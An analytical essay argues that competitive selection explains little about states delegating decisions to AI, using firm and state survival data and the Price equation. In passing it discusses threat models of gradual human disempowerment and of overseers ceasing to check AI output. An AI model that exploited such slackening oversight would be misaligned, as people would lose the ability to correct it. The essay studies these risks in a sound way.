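# Why evolutionary selection among firms is a poor model for delegation to AI by states

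## What does it mean to say that competition will make states delegate to AI?

Governments make a very large number of decisions about individual people, such as who gets a disability payment, which tax returns to audit, and whether to grant a visa. Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make such a decision, or in effect settle it, where an official used to. Many writers on the risks of advanced AI expect delegation to spread through government whether or not anyone much wants it, and they often give competition as the reason. Their argument, which comes from the study of firms and before that from evolutionary biology, is that organisations that delegate do better than those that hold back, until eventually only those that delegate remain. It is much less clear that this argument applies to states.

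### Degrees of delegation

Delegation comes in degrees, which an imaginary benefits office can illustrate. Someone claims disability benefit and sends in a form and some medical records. A caseworker reads the file, and she also sees a recommendation from an AI system to pay, refuse or ask for more evidence. If she overrules the system in one case out of five, she is taking advice. If she overrules it in one case out of five hundred, the system has in effect settled the claims, although a rate that low could also mean that she and the system simply agree. (The office could find out by slipping in recommendations that it knows to be wrong and counting how many she catches.)

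The next stage is nominal review. The law still requires a human signature, but the caseworker now has 300 recommendations to approve in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. That gives her 90 seconds for each file, including the medical records. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, worry about the military version of this, in which the human who is meant to approve each action only clicks "accept, accept, accept". When there is no review, the system pays or refuses claims by itself, and a person looks at a claim only if the claimant appeals.

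An office that uses AI for advice can gradually stop reviewing that advice without deciding to. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines overseers who check an AI's output carefully at first, then drop the checks to save effort after months or years without a correction. So two states with the same law on human review may delegate to very different degrees, and comparing only their laws would not reveal the difference.

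It also matters whether a government can reverse the delegation. Legislatures have long delegated decisions to bodies they do not run day to day, such as central banks and regulators. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) attributes the success of such arrangements to the legislature's ability to monitor the body, assess its work and revoke its powers. A government that lets an AI system decide benefit claims keeps that ability only while someone on its staff can still judge a claim. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose such skills as they come to depend on automated processes.

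### From firms to states

In the argument for firms, two companies sell the same goods, and one lets an AI system set prices, order stock and approve refunds while the other keeps its managers. If the system is good enough, the first company has lower costs and reacts in minutes rather than days. It undercuts its rival and takes its customers, and the rival must then delegate too, shrink or close. Both owners might have preferred to keep people in charge, but their preferences make no difference to the outcome, a point the economist Armen Alchian made about markets in general in 1950.

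Extended from firms to states, the argument is that a state whose officials still make every decision themselves has a slower and costlier administration, so its economy does worse and rivals that delegate to AI pull ahead.

A state is the lasting territorial organisation, such as France. A government is the set of people who hold office in it at a given time, and an agency is one administrative body within the state, such as the tax office. A government ends when it loses an election, and an agency may end when a minister merges it with another. A state ends only when it loses its sovereignty, which is the nearest equivalent to a firm's closure or takeover. If voters remove a government because benefit claims take nine months, they have punished poor performance, but the state still exists, and the benefits office most likely does too.

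With that settled, the extended argument comes down to four premises:

1. States differ in how much they delegate to AI.
2. Delegation improves a state's performance, in whatever respects decide its fate.
3. States that perform poorly shrink or vanish.
4. The states that survive pass their practice on, to their own later governments and to whatever takes the place of the losers.

Hendrycks uses a similar list of conditions for natural selection, which he takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin: variation, retention (each version resembles the one before it) and differential fitness (some variants spread faster than others). Premises 2 and 3 divide differential fitness into two steps. The division hardly matters for a firm, because cost savings increase profit and a firm that keeps losing money cannot pay its bills. It matters for a state, because delegation might make the administration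 much better, for example by speeding up the benefits office, without changing the state's chances of survival.

Hendrycks also applies Lewontin's conditions to AI systems rather than to states. In his account, AI agents are the population that evolves, and companies and countries are part of the environment that selects among them. His account could be entirely right even if states don't evolve in the same way.

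A piece of mathematics that Hendrycks mentions, the Price equation, helps to show what is at issue. Let $z_i$ be the share of its decisions that state $i$ delegates, and let $w_i$ be the factor by which the state's size (its economic output, say) changes over some period, with $w_i = 0$ for a state that vanishes. If averages count each state in proportion to its initial size, the change in average delegation is given by

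$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i) + \mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)$$

The covariance measures selection, and it is positive when the states that delegate more also grow more or survive more often. The other term covers every change that governments make to their own practice, for whatever reason, including copying a neighbour.

Suppose two states of equal size delegate 20% and 60% of their decisions to AI, so that the average, weighted by size, is 40%. If the heavier delegator doubles in size while the other stays the same, and neither changes how much it delegates, the average rises to about 47%. The evolutionary argument concerns this kind of change, which comes from the covariance between delegation and growth. If instead neither state grows but the lighter delegator copies the heavier one, the average rises to 60%. An observer who saw only the averages could not tell which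 process caused the rise.

A defender could reply that evolution does not require anyone to die. Hendrycks counts imitation as a form of retention, and in his scenario corporations with less capable AI designs copy the more capable ones. One can then say that the practice of delegating evolves and that states are its carriers. This description is acceptable, but it greatly weakens the argument. A practice that spreads by imitation has to appeal to the people who copy it, but it may still harm them. Hendrycks discusses ideologies that spread at the expense of those who held them. If delegation spread like that, the fact that every state delegated would not be evidence that states needed to do so to survive.

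### What the main texts say about states

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from an international system with no central authority. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that each state relies on its own strength because help from others is uncertain, and therefore tries to preserve its power relative to other states. They treat AI as a new source of economic and military power. They add that inventing a technology is not enough. Britain, for example, introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany had adopted it more systematically by the Second.

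All this gives governments a reason to adopt AI, but it does not describe a process that removes governments that don't. When Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people lose control by small steps, they write about compulsion in two settings, commerce and defence. In commerce, those who refuse to let AI guide their decisions are "outpaced by competitors who do". In defence, a modern force without AI "would be outmatched". Military rivalry may well be a special case, since war is the most obvious way for one state to end another. Tax offices and benefits agencies are not among their examples. They do describe a threat to national survival, a rival with a "strategic monopoly" on power, but that threat comes from the rival's weapons, and automating every benefit claim would not make a country any safer from it.

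The other main text is *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the institutions they live under, as AI takes over the work those institutions used to need people for. The central worry about the state is that one funded mainly by taxes on AI profits, and no longer by its citizens' labour, has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

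Kulveit and colleagues name three incentives for a state to bring AI into its work: geopolitical competition, administrative efficiency and enhanced control. Only the first involves other states. Administrative efficiency would appeal even to a state with no rivals, because cheaper claims processing saves money whatever other countries do. Enhanced control is about a government's own population, and a ruler who wanted to watch or steer that population more closely would want AI with or without foreign rivals.

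None of the three requires a state to cease to exist. Even geopolitical competition works as an incentive on officials who expect to fall behind and act before that happens. The outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear depends on states surviving. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical commentary, quotes a passage from their work in which humans "nominally maintain sovereignty" while AI systems do much of the work of implementing the law. The state in that passage still functions well as an organisation but is no longer accountable to people.

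David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, makes a historical argument that sounds closer to selection. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he explains the rise of liberal democracy by rivalry between nations. He says that countries that educated their people and let them share in power ended up with stronger armies and more productive economies. That explanation is compatible with undemocratic states disappearing, with their losing ground, or with their rulers copying what worked abroad. These three histories would support quite different predictions about AI.

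### The strong claim and the weak claim

Writers on this subject tend to conflate two claims. The strong claim is that states that do not delegate to AI disappear and are replaced by states that do. The weak claim is that states come under pressure to delegate. The strong claim requires all four premises. The weak claim requires only that people in office believe delegation would help them, or fear what happens without it, because ministers feel the pressure rather than the state itself.

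Kulveit and colleagues make the weak claim, and Hendrycks and colleagues make at most the weak claim about civilian administration. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, also makes it, writing in its *gradual disempowerment summary* that states find it easier to defer to AI when they compete with other states that have already largely automated.

An intermediate position is that the laggards survive but lose influence. Hendrycks comes near to it in a scenario he labels hypothetical, where companies and countries that resist "will simply be outcompeted" and those that go along expand their influence. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* examines whether the country that leads in AI might outgrow all the others economically without any aggression. But it is about the leader's economy, and a country could have a booming AI industry while its benefits office still processes claims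 on paper.

None of these writers says that a state will cease to exist because its officials kept deciding benefit claims themselves. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued in the post *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that countries run by a single AI could "out-compete any other countries" unwilling to do the same. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) In 2019 Rohin Shah, who was summarising the post for a newsletter, agreed that direct military competition would create such a pressure, but asked what countries are competing on without it, and what makes the less efficient ones vanish.

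Dai (2019) conceded that, short of military conflict, the less efficient countries "won't disappear", but said they would fall behind in resources and bargaining power. Shah answered that this would influence governments only if they thought through the long-term consequences of AI, considered this argument and trusted it enough to act on it. Natural selection has a feedback loop that works without such foresight, and Shah could see no such loop between countries. Dai said he had oversimplified and named other forces that would act sooner: domestic politics, economic processes inside each country, the desire of leaders and voters for power and prestige, and war. All of these except war are reasons for a government to change its own practice, so they belong to the second term of the Price equation.

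Dai's historical example supports this. When the Soviet planned economy looked as if it might outperform the market economies, many people in the West supported a switch to central planning. The pressure to switch was real, but it came from a belief that central planning performed better, which turned out to be wrong. Dai calls this a cautionary tale about predicting the future from theory.

Dai also quotes a passage in which Carl Shulman, another writer on the future of AI, imagines a world where software copies of human minds do the work. If one nation allowed a very productive use of such minds and others forbade it, Shulman writes, the others might abandon their rules to avoid being left behind, or the permissive nation might spread its values as it grew, by military force if necessary. The passage thus includes copying, growth and conquest, all of which end with the same practice everywhere.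 But a government that abandons a rule out of fear can restore it when the fear passes, which a conquered state cannot do.

Even the weak claim leaves open how strong the pressure is. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, whose author calls it very rough, estimates that dozens of people control the leading AI companies and the states at the front of AI development. It asks why they would compete so hard that they lost power themselves, at least if their AI systems told them the truth about where things were heading. So few players, dealing with each other repeatedly, could plausibly agree to hold back. The essay's attempt at the best case for Kulveit and colleagues has about twenty frontier AI companies and several geopolitical blocs, and the pressure comes largely from there being so many competitors. A market can have thousands of firms, with new ones arriving every year, whereas there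 are about 200 states, and only a few of them lead in AI.

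## How does the market spread a practice among firms, and how fast?

Economists have disagreed since the 1950s about how much of the spread of a business practice comes from firms closing and new ones opening in their place. This turnover happens all the time, so the evolutionary argument seems to fit firms naturally.

### Profit as the test

Economics textbooks assumed that firms maximise profit, but a manager who cannot foresee the results of her choices cannot know which one will earn the most. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, accepted this objection and argued that economists could still predict a good deal, because profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, whatever mixture of reasoning and luck produced the result.

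Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. None of them had foresight, though an onlooker might think they did. Alchian applies the same reasoning to wages. If wages rise and every businessman tells a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce, the industry will still come to use less labour for each unit of capital, because firms that already employed fewer people have lower costs and survive more often. Delegation to AI could spread this way through an industry whose managers never gave it much thought, if it lowered costs.

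A firm only has to do better than its competitors, so the winner may still be mediocre, and the market can't favour a practice that no firm has tried. Long survival is also weak evidence of merit. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the early winner has lost the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, by luck alone. Similarly, if thousands of firms delegate to AI this year, a few will probably be thriving in twenty years whether or not delegation helped them.

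Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit, because a business whose habits happen to maximise profit gains the resources to expand. A business with other habits loses resources and survives only if outsiders keep adding more. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a special issue of a management journal, treats this as the extreme form of the selection argument and Alchian's version as much milder.

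The economist Sidney Winter examined Friedman's claim in his doctoral dissertation. In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalls that his simple models of an evolving industry supported the claim only under certain assumptions, several of which Friedman had not mentioned. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximise expected payments to their owners eventually go bankrupt, because they keep too little in reserve to survive a run of losses.

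Winter and Richard Nelson set out a fuller mechanism in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their theory, firms follow decision rules, or routines, such as a fixed way of setting prices. A firm mostly keeps its routines from one year to the next, so its profit in one year helps predict its profit in the next, and selection can act on these lasting differences between firms. Profitable firms reinvest their earnings and grow, while unprofitable ones shrink. Firms also search for better routines, so they can improve on the ones they started with.

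Blume and Easley explain that the most profitable type of firm takes over in this model when prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. If prices can move, inefficient firms sometimes drive out efficient ones, because the ranking of firms by profit changes as capital flows between them. Similarly, an AI pricing system that earns a lot against human managers might earn very little once most competitors use it.

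### How fast exit works by itself

A simple model gives a rough idea of the speed. Suppose an industry has a constant number of firms, and a share $x$ of them delegate to AI. Delegating firms close at a yearly rate $\delta$. The others close at the rate $\delta + s$, where $s$ is the extra yearly risk of closing that comes from not delegating. New firms immediately replace those that close, and they delegate in the same proportion as existing firms.

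Across the whole industry, firms close at the rate $\delta + s(1-x)$, and a share $x$ of their replacements delegate. The share of delegating firms therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\delta x + x\,[\delta + s(1-x)] = s\,x(1-x)$$

This is the replicator equation, the standard description of selection between two types. The ordinary closure rate $\delta$ has dropped out, so an industry can have very high turnover without changing its practices. The factor $x(1-x)$ is the variance of a yes-or-no trait, and the right-hand side is the covariance term of the Price equation for this case.

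The solution is easiest to read in terms of odds, meaning the number of delegating firms for each firm that does not delegate:

$$\frac{x(t)}{1-x(t)} = \frac{x(0)}{1-x(0)}\,e^{st}$$

For the share of firms that delegate to rise from 10% to 90%, the odds must grow from 1/9 to 9. That is an 81-fold increase, which takes $\ln(81)/s$ years, or about $4.4/s$. If $s$ is 0.10, that is about 44 years. In an industry of 1,000 firms, the number that delegate would rise from 100 to about 109 in the first year. Even at the halfway point, where change is fastest, the number would rise by only about 25 in a year. The earlier rise from 1% to 10% would take another 24 years.

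An extra risk of 0.10 is very large. ABC Money's *UK business births rise to 326,000 as deaths fall to 271,000* (2026) reports Office for National Statistics figures showing that 9.4% of roughly 2.9 million active UK businesses closed in 2025, while new businesses amounted to 11.3% of the total. The figures are provisional and include every business that stopped trading, even a café that shut because its owner retired. They are also not broken down by whether firms delegate, so they give the total exit rate, not $s$.

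Closure rates do give a rough upper limit on $s$. Suppose that 10% of firms delegated to AI and that those firms never closed. If the overall closure rate stayed at 9.4%, the remaining firms would be closing at about 10.4% a year, and $s$ would be about 0.10. So at present closure rates, the 44-year figure already assumes that firms that delegate to AI never close.

If delegating firms could cut prices sharply, however, other firms might close far more often. Transport and storage, the UK industry group with the highest closure rate, lost 22.4% of its businesses in 2023, though only 14.3% in 2025. An $s$ of 0.30 would shorten the 44 years to about 15, but firms that don't delegate would have to close at a rate above 22.4% a year for more than a decade.

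### New firms and growing firms

The model also assumes that new firms take up AI only as often as existing ones do. This probably understates adoption by new firms, which have no old system to replace and no managers whose jobs are at stake. If, at the other extreme, every new firm delegates and existing firms never change, the firms that don't delegate disappear at the rate $\delta + s$, and the share that delegates rises from 10% to 90% in $\ln(9)/(\delta + s)$ years. With $\delta$ at 0.10 and no survival advantage, ordinary turnover alone produces this rise in about 22 years.

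However, counting firms overstates the effect of entry, because most new firms are tiny. ONS recorded 317,000 business births in the UK in 2024, but its separate count of employers recorded only about 97,000 births of firms with two or more employees. Many new firms also close early. Only 38.4% of the businesses born in 2019 were still active five years later. Most firms in an industry could therefore delegate to AI while a few large, older companies with human managers still did most of the business.

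Growth therefore matters more than the number of firms. Alchian expected well-placed firms to grow relative to the rest as well as survive more often. If $x$ is delegating firms' share of sales, and their sales grow faster than other firms' by a yearly rate $g$, then $x$ follows the same equation with $g$ in place of $s$, even if no firm disappears. A growth advantage can be much larger than a survival advantage, since a successful firm can double its sales in a year.

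| What drives the spread | Assumed yearly rates | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Exit, with a small disadvantage for firms that do not delegate | s = 0.02 | 220 |
| Exit, with a large disadvantage | s = 0.10 | 44 |
| Exit during an upheaval | s = 0.30 | 15 |
| Entry, if every new firm delegates | δ = 0.10, s = 0 | 22 |
| Growth of delegating firms | g = 0.20 | 22 |
| Growth and exit together | g = 0.20, s = 0.10 | 15 |

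*The first four rows give shares of firms, the last two shares of sales.*

Rapid growth is rare, though. The ONS classes a business as high-growth if it has at least ten employees and its employment rises by more than 20% a year on average over three years. According to ABC Money, 13,940 businesses met this definition in 2025, or 4.7% of those large enough to qualify. A whole class of firms would be very unlikely to outgrow the rest by 20 percentage points a year for two decades. Employment may be the wrong measure, since a firm that delegates to AI might increase its sales without hiring anyone.

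A firm can also fund its growth with investors' money as well as its own profits. Blume and Easley point out that investors with mistaken expectations may put capital into inefficient firms, whose fate then depends on how those investors fare. Investors' enthusiasm for AI could let firms that delegate to it grow for some years before anyone knew whether delegation was profitable.

### Fear of failure

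A shop owner who sees a competitor take her customers can buy the same software next month, so a practice can spread without any firm going bankrupt. The slow timings in the table all leave out this kind of copying, because they are calculated as if existing firms never change their practices.

Imitation is central to Alchian's version of evolution, where it plays the part of heredity, innovation that of mutation, and profit that of natural selection. Managers who cannot tell why a competitor succeeded copy whatever the successful firms seem to have in common, and he thought conventional mark-ups and accounting ratios began this way. Imitation also spares a manager from deciding for herself, and people blame her less for a failure if she followed the usual practice than if she tried something new. She might therefore adopt AI because respected competitors have done so, with very little evidence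 that it made them money.

The closure rate does not limit the speed of this process. One well-publicised bankruptcy could lead a hundred boards to change their firms' practice within a year. But such changes belong to the second term of the Price equation, which covers organisations that alter their own practice, even though competition prompted them. Nelson counts this among the important differences from biology, since innovation and selection in the economy are deliberate to a considerable degree and often rest on fairly good knowledge.

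If most companies in an industry adopt AI within five years, natural selection among firms is unlikely to be the main cause. Too few firms would have closed in that time, and adopters would have needed an enormous advantage to outgrow the rest so quickly. Much of the change would have to come from existing firms that learned of AI, wanted its benefits or feared the consequences of doing without it. The shape of the adoption curve would not show which process was responsible, because copying and elimination can both produce an S-shaped curve.

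### Evidence from productivity

Productivity research gives some idea of how these processes have combined in practice. Economists divide an industry's productivity growth into improvement within existing workplaces and reallocation between them. A steel mill improves when it learns to make more steel from the same inputs, while reallocation happens when customers leave it for a better mill, or when it closes and a better one opens.

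A 2001 study by Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan divided productivity growth in American manufacturing between 1977 and 1987 by source. By their main method, about half of the growth came from continuing plants becoming more productive, about a quarter from new plants replacing closing ones, and the rest from shifts of output among continuing plants. Under another common method, improvement within plants accounts for a larger share.

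In American retail during the 1990s, by contrast, the same economists found that nearly all the growth in labour productivity came from new shops replacing less productive ones. This is about the closest match to Alchian's picture in the evidence, but many of the new shops belonged to large national chains. Data on shops count a new branch as an entrant, even though it is an existing company expanding. Both studies are old and American, and neither is about AI, but they show that the balance between improvement and replacement can differ greatly between industries.

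Firms that sell similar goods differ widely in productivity, which suggests that selection among them is slow or incomplete. Chad Syverson's 2011 review, *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. Part of the gap may come from faulty measurement or from differences in what the plants make. But the gaps also tend to last, which means that many of the less productive plants stay in business.

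Management practices are one likely source of productivity gaps between firms. For a 2007 study, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had interviewers score 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 practices, such as how they tracked performance and dealt with poor performers. Higher scores went with higher productivity. Badly managed firms were more common where competition was weak, and also where a family had passed control to the eldest son. The link with competition fits the evolutionary argument, but it does not show whether competition closes badly managed firms or frightens their managers into doing better.

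Weak firms last for several reasons. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes simulations by Carroll and Harrison in which competition took a very long time to reach a settled state, and weaker strategies often survived if they had gained a strong enough foothold early on. In Barnett's work, large organisations also have institutional advantages that keep them alive even when they are poor competitors. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens show that if luck is persistent and occasionally extreme, the firms with the best results may owe them more to luck than to skill, so selection can favour the less skilled. A handful of spectacular successes among firms that gambled on AI would therefore be weak evidence about whether delegation is a good idea for the average firm.

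The evolutionary model is still a reasonable guide to where an industry is heading over several decades, at least where many firms sell similar products, newcomers can enter, and nobody covers failing firms' losses. It is a poor guide to how quickly the industry will get there, and it gives little assurance that the winning practice is the best available. Even this slow process depends on firms closing at a rate that would be extraordinary among states. If states disappeared as often as UK businesses did in 2025, the world would lose about 19 of its roughly 200 states every year.

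## Do states fail or disappear often enough for selection to work?

States disappear far less often than firms do. According to J. C. Sharman's *War, Selection, and Micro-States* (2015), more than one American firm in ten exits each year, but since 1815 fewer than one state in a thousand has exited in an average year.

### How many states have died

Other counts are higher than Sharman's because researchers define state death differently. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, defines it as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. By her count, one state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when the world had about 65 states, roughly a third as many as now. That is roughly five deaths per thousand states each year, or five times Sharman's maximum. According to Fazal's book *State Death*, nearly half the states on a map of 1816 no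 longer exist, which over nearly two centuries works out at less than 0.4% a year.

Most of the difference between the two counts probably comes from the periods they cover and how they treat states that later regained independence. Conquest nearly stopped after 1945 while the number of states multiplied, so an average that includes recent decades is much lower. Fazal estimates that about half of the states that have died violently since 1816 later regained independence. Her definition of state death even covers the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq, which changed neither country's borders.

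One state death every three years from 1816 to 1945 makes about 43. If half of those states came back, about 21 were lost permanently. Adding up the number of states in each year since 1816 gives roughly 19,000 state-years, so a rough estimate of permanent losses is slightly more than one state in a thousand per year, which is close to Sharman's figure. Permanent loss is the better measure for the evolutionary argument because a state that regains its independence can bring back its old laws and officials, although some of the occupier's practices may stay.

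All these counts leave out many states that European empires conquered. According to Rorotoko's *Before Colonization* (2025), an article about a book on precolonial states, systematic studies have typically excluded non-Western states. Fazal cites Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, which signed treaties with Britain but never received a British diplomatic mission. Britain annexed all three in the 1840s and 1850s. The true nineteenth-century death rate was therefore higher than five in a thousand, perhaps much higher.

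### What these rates imply

For firms, the replicator equation gave about $4.4/s$ years for delegation to rise from 10% to 90%, where $s$ is the extra yearly risk of exit that comes from not delegating. Sharman's rate of one in a thousand covers deaths from every cause. Suppose, very generously, that every one of those deaths falls on a state that does not delegate to AI, so that $s$ is 0.001. The rise then takes

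$$\frac{\ln 81}{0.001} \approx 4{,}400 \text{ years}$$

In a world of 200 states, the number that delegate would rise from 20 to 180 over that time, an average of one more state every 27 or 28 years.

The formula assumes that new states delegate as often as existing ones. A defender of the selection argument could reply that a conqueror brings its own administration, so a delegating state always replaces one that did not delegate. That assumption halves the time the formula gives.

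| Yearly death rate | Basis | Years from 10% to 90%, if new states resemble existing ones | Years if every new state delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Sharman's maximum for states since 1815 | 4,400 | 2,200 |
| 0.0025 | Fazal's count for 1816–1945, minus half for states that came back | 1,760 | 880 |
| 0.005 | Fazal's full count for 1816–1945 | 880 | 440 |
| 0.10 | Roughly the rate for firms | 44 | 22 |

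*All rows assume that only organisations that do not delegate ever exit.*

Even at the nineteenth century's rate of conquest, selection would be far too slow to explain a change in administration that takes decades. Including the colonial conquests missing from the counts might double or triple that rate, but selection would still take centuries.

State deaths do come in clusters, however. Between 1859 and 1871, about a dozen Italian and German states lost their independence as Italy and Germany unified, which is probably the best historical case for the evolutionary argument. Piedmont, which led Italian unification, extended its system of local administration to the whole kingdom in 1865, replacing those of the states it had absorbed. But in Germany, Bavaria kept its ministries and civil service after giving up its independence. So even when many states die in a short time, the winning state's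 administration doesn't always replace the others.

### Whether the right states die

The 4,400-year estimate also depends on an assumption very favourable to selection, that every state death results from a failure to delegate. If states die for reasons unrelated to how they are run, $s$ is close to zero however many die.

Geography seems to matter most to whether a state survives. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, estimated states' yearly risk of death and found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than others. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer first, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. Military weakness and a lack of allies, which standard theories of international politics would treat as the main risks, did not reliably predict violent death. Fazal calls the link between power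 and survival "tenuous".

Poland, for example, began reforming its government after losing territory to Austria, Prussia and Russia in 1772, and in 1791 it adopted a constitution that strengthened the central administration. Russia invaded the following year in support of the constitution's opponents, and by 1795 the three neighbours had divided the rest of the country among themselves. They preferred a weak Poland to a better-run one, so administrative reform may even have made Poland more likely to disappear.

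Later research broadly supports the emphasis on geography. Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, defines states more widely, including organisations that control a populated territory but lack diplomatic recognition. This gives him many more deaths to study, and he too finds no relation between a state's strength and its death. States that win wars do not survive longer either. But Kristian Skrede Gleditsch, in a short note on the book, reports that defeat raises the risk of death. Both could be true if losing a war shortens a state's life but winning one does not lengthen it.

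Researchers agree less about whether territorial disputes also cause state death. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen's *When States Die* (2012) argues that they do, but Lemke's chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) supports only the buffer explanation. This disagreement matters little for delegation to AI, because a government cannot escape a dangerous position between two rivals or settle a border dispute by using AI to process tax returns faster.

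Recognition by other states also protects a state, and it depends only loosely on performance. The sociologist David Strang (1991), in *Anomaly and Commonplace in European Political Expansion*, finds that Western powers were much less likely to colonise a polity they recognised as sovereign. Sovereign states were also much less likely than dependencies to merge or dissolve. Some of this could be circular, because European governments may have withheld recognition from places they already meant to conquer. Even so, Strang argues that the pattern is hard to explain by the balance of power and is better explained by a community of states that recognise one another.

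If the international system eliminated badly organised states, very small ones should be in the most danger, since almost any larger country could take them over. Sharman therefore did fieldwork in St Kitts and Nevis (about 50,000 people), Seychelles (about 120,000) and Nauru (about 12,000). He found little sign that their governments feared for the state's survival or chose institutions to protect it. The nearest St Kitts and Nevis has come to breaking up was a referendum in 1998, when about 62% of voters on Nevis chose to secede, short of the two-thirds that the constitution requires. Sharman's *Sovereignty at the Extremes* (2016) describes the present international system as permissive, in that it lets very small states multiply and survive.

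### Why insolvency does not remove a state

These three small states have all been unable to pay their debts at some point since 2000. Seychelles defaulted in 2008, and St Kitts and Nevis renegotiated its debts in 2011 and 2012. Nauru had spent or lost most of the fortune it made from phosphate mining. Its creditors forced the sale of its office tower in Melbourne in 2004, and in 2005 an American government bank repossessed its national airline's only aircraft. A firm in that position would very likely have closed. Nauru kept its territory and its seat at the United Nations, and went on earning money from fishing licences, foreign aid and an Australian detention centre.

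A court can close a company that cannot pay its debts and divide what is left among the creditors, but no court can do this to a state. Creditors can sue a state, but most countries' laws protect property a foreign state uses for public purposes, such as embassies and warships, from seizure. In practice, the government and its creditors bargain, often for years, while the International Monetary Fund lends the government money on condition that it changes its policies.

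Argentina stopped paying on more than $80 billion of bonds at the end of 2001, and five men held the presidency within two weeks. Most bondholders eventually accepted new bonds worth much less than the old ones. A few held out, and in 2012 one persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy training ship, which was held until an international tribunal ordered its release. Argentina settled with the main holdouts in 2016. Throughout these fifteen years, it kept the same borders and went on collecting taxes and paying pensions.

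At least one country did lose its independence because of insolvency. Newfoundland was a self-governing dominion of the British Empire when the Depression left it unable to pay its debts. In 1933 its legislature agreed to give up self-government, Britain appointed a commission to run the country, and Newfoundland joined Canada in 1949. But Britain was willing to take over and already had close ties to Newfoundland. No country was ready to take over Argentina, or would have gained much from trying.

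American cities can go bankrupt, and they survive it too. Detroit filed for bankruptcy in July 2013 with debts and other obligations of about $18 billion. Its services were failing, with police taking nearly an hour on average to respond to a call and about 40% of street lights not working. But under US municipal bankruptcy law, a judge cannot close a city or order it to sell its property. Michigan had already appointed an emergency manager, who took over most of the powers of the mayor and council. Detroit left bankruptcy in December 2014 with about $7 billion less debt. Many retired city workers lost part of their pensions, but the city kept its boundaries and its art collection and set aside money for better services.

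No better-run city took Detroit's place when it became insolvent, but insolvency can still change how a place is governed. An emergency manager or the IMF could insist on automating benefit claims to save money, and a government short of cash might agree. The same organisation would then be adopting a new practice under pressure, which belongs to the second term of the Price equation.

### Do agencies die?

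States contain thousands of agencies, and governments close agencies much more often than states disappear. Selection might therefore work among agencies even if it does not work among states.

Herbert Kaufman, a political scientist, made the first systematic count in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Of the 175 organisations he listed as part of the American federal government in 1923, 148 still existed in 1973. The loss of the other 27 is a death rate of about 0.3% a year, which is closer to the rate for states than for firms.

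David Lewis reached a very different result in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). Of the American federal agencies created after 1946, 62% had ended by 1997. Part of the gap arises because Kaufman compared two years half a century apart, so he missed every agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, and his list included many young and minor bodies that were easier to abolish. If 62% of agencies end within about 25 years, the rate is roughly 4% a year. That is less than half the closure rate of UK businesses in 2025, but far higher than any rate recorded for states.

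If all of those deaths were among agencies that did not delegate to AI, $s$ would be about 0.04 and the rise from 10% to 90% would take about 110 years. That would be slow but not absurd, so it matters why agencies close. Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes, since an agency is in more danger once its opponents hold office. *The Politics of Agency Death* (2016), by Oliver James and colleagues, compared the survival of British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 with their records against official targets. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close. Ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that received a lot of media attention.

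Official targets are an imperfect measure of performance, and ministers sometimes close an agency because it has failed. Britain's Child Support Agency, which collected maintenance payments from absent parents, had a huge backlog and a new computer system that worked badly. In 2006 the government announced that it would abolish the agency. A new commission took over the work in 2008, and the Department for Work and Pensions took it over in 2012. Many of the cases and staff moved with the work.

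Closing an agency does not have the same effect as closing a firm, mainly because the people it serves cannot switch to a competitor. When a shop closes, its customers choose among the shops that remain, and the better ones grow. A parent who was owed child maintenance had no rival agency to turn to. Ministers decided where the work would go and how the new body would do it, and they could have chosen more automation, less automation, or the same software under a new name. So the closure rate of agencies shows how often governments reorganise, but it is very weak evidence of whether better practices replace worse ones.

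### Growth without death

Among firms, a practice can spread much faster through growth than through closures, and states also grow at different rates. China's share of world output, adjusted for price differences, rose from about 2% in 1980 to about 19% in the mid-2020s. If a group of delegating states outgrew the rest at that pace, their share of world output would go from 10% to 90% in roughly 80 years. China's rise was exceptional, and much of it came from catching up with richer countries, so 80 years is about as fast as anyone could expect.

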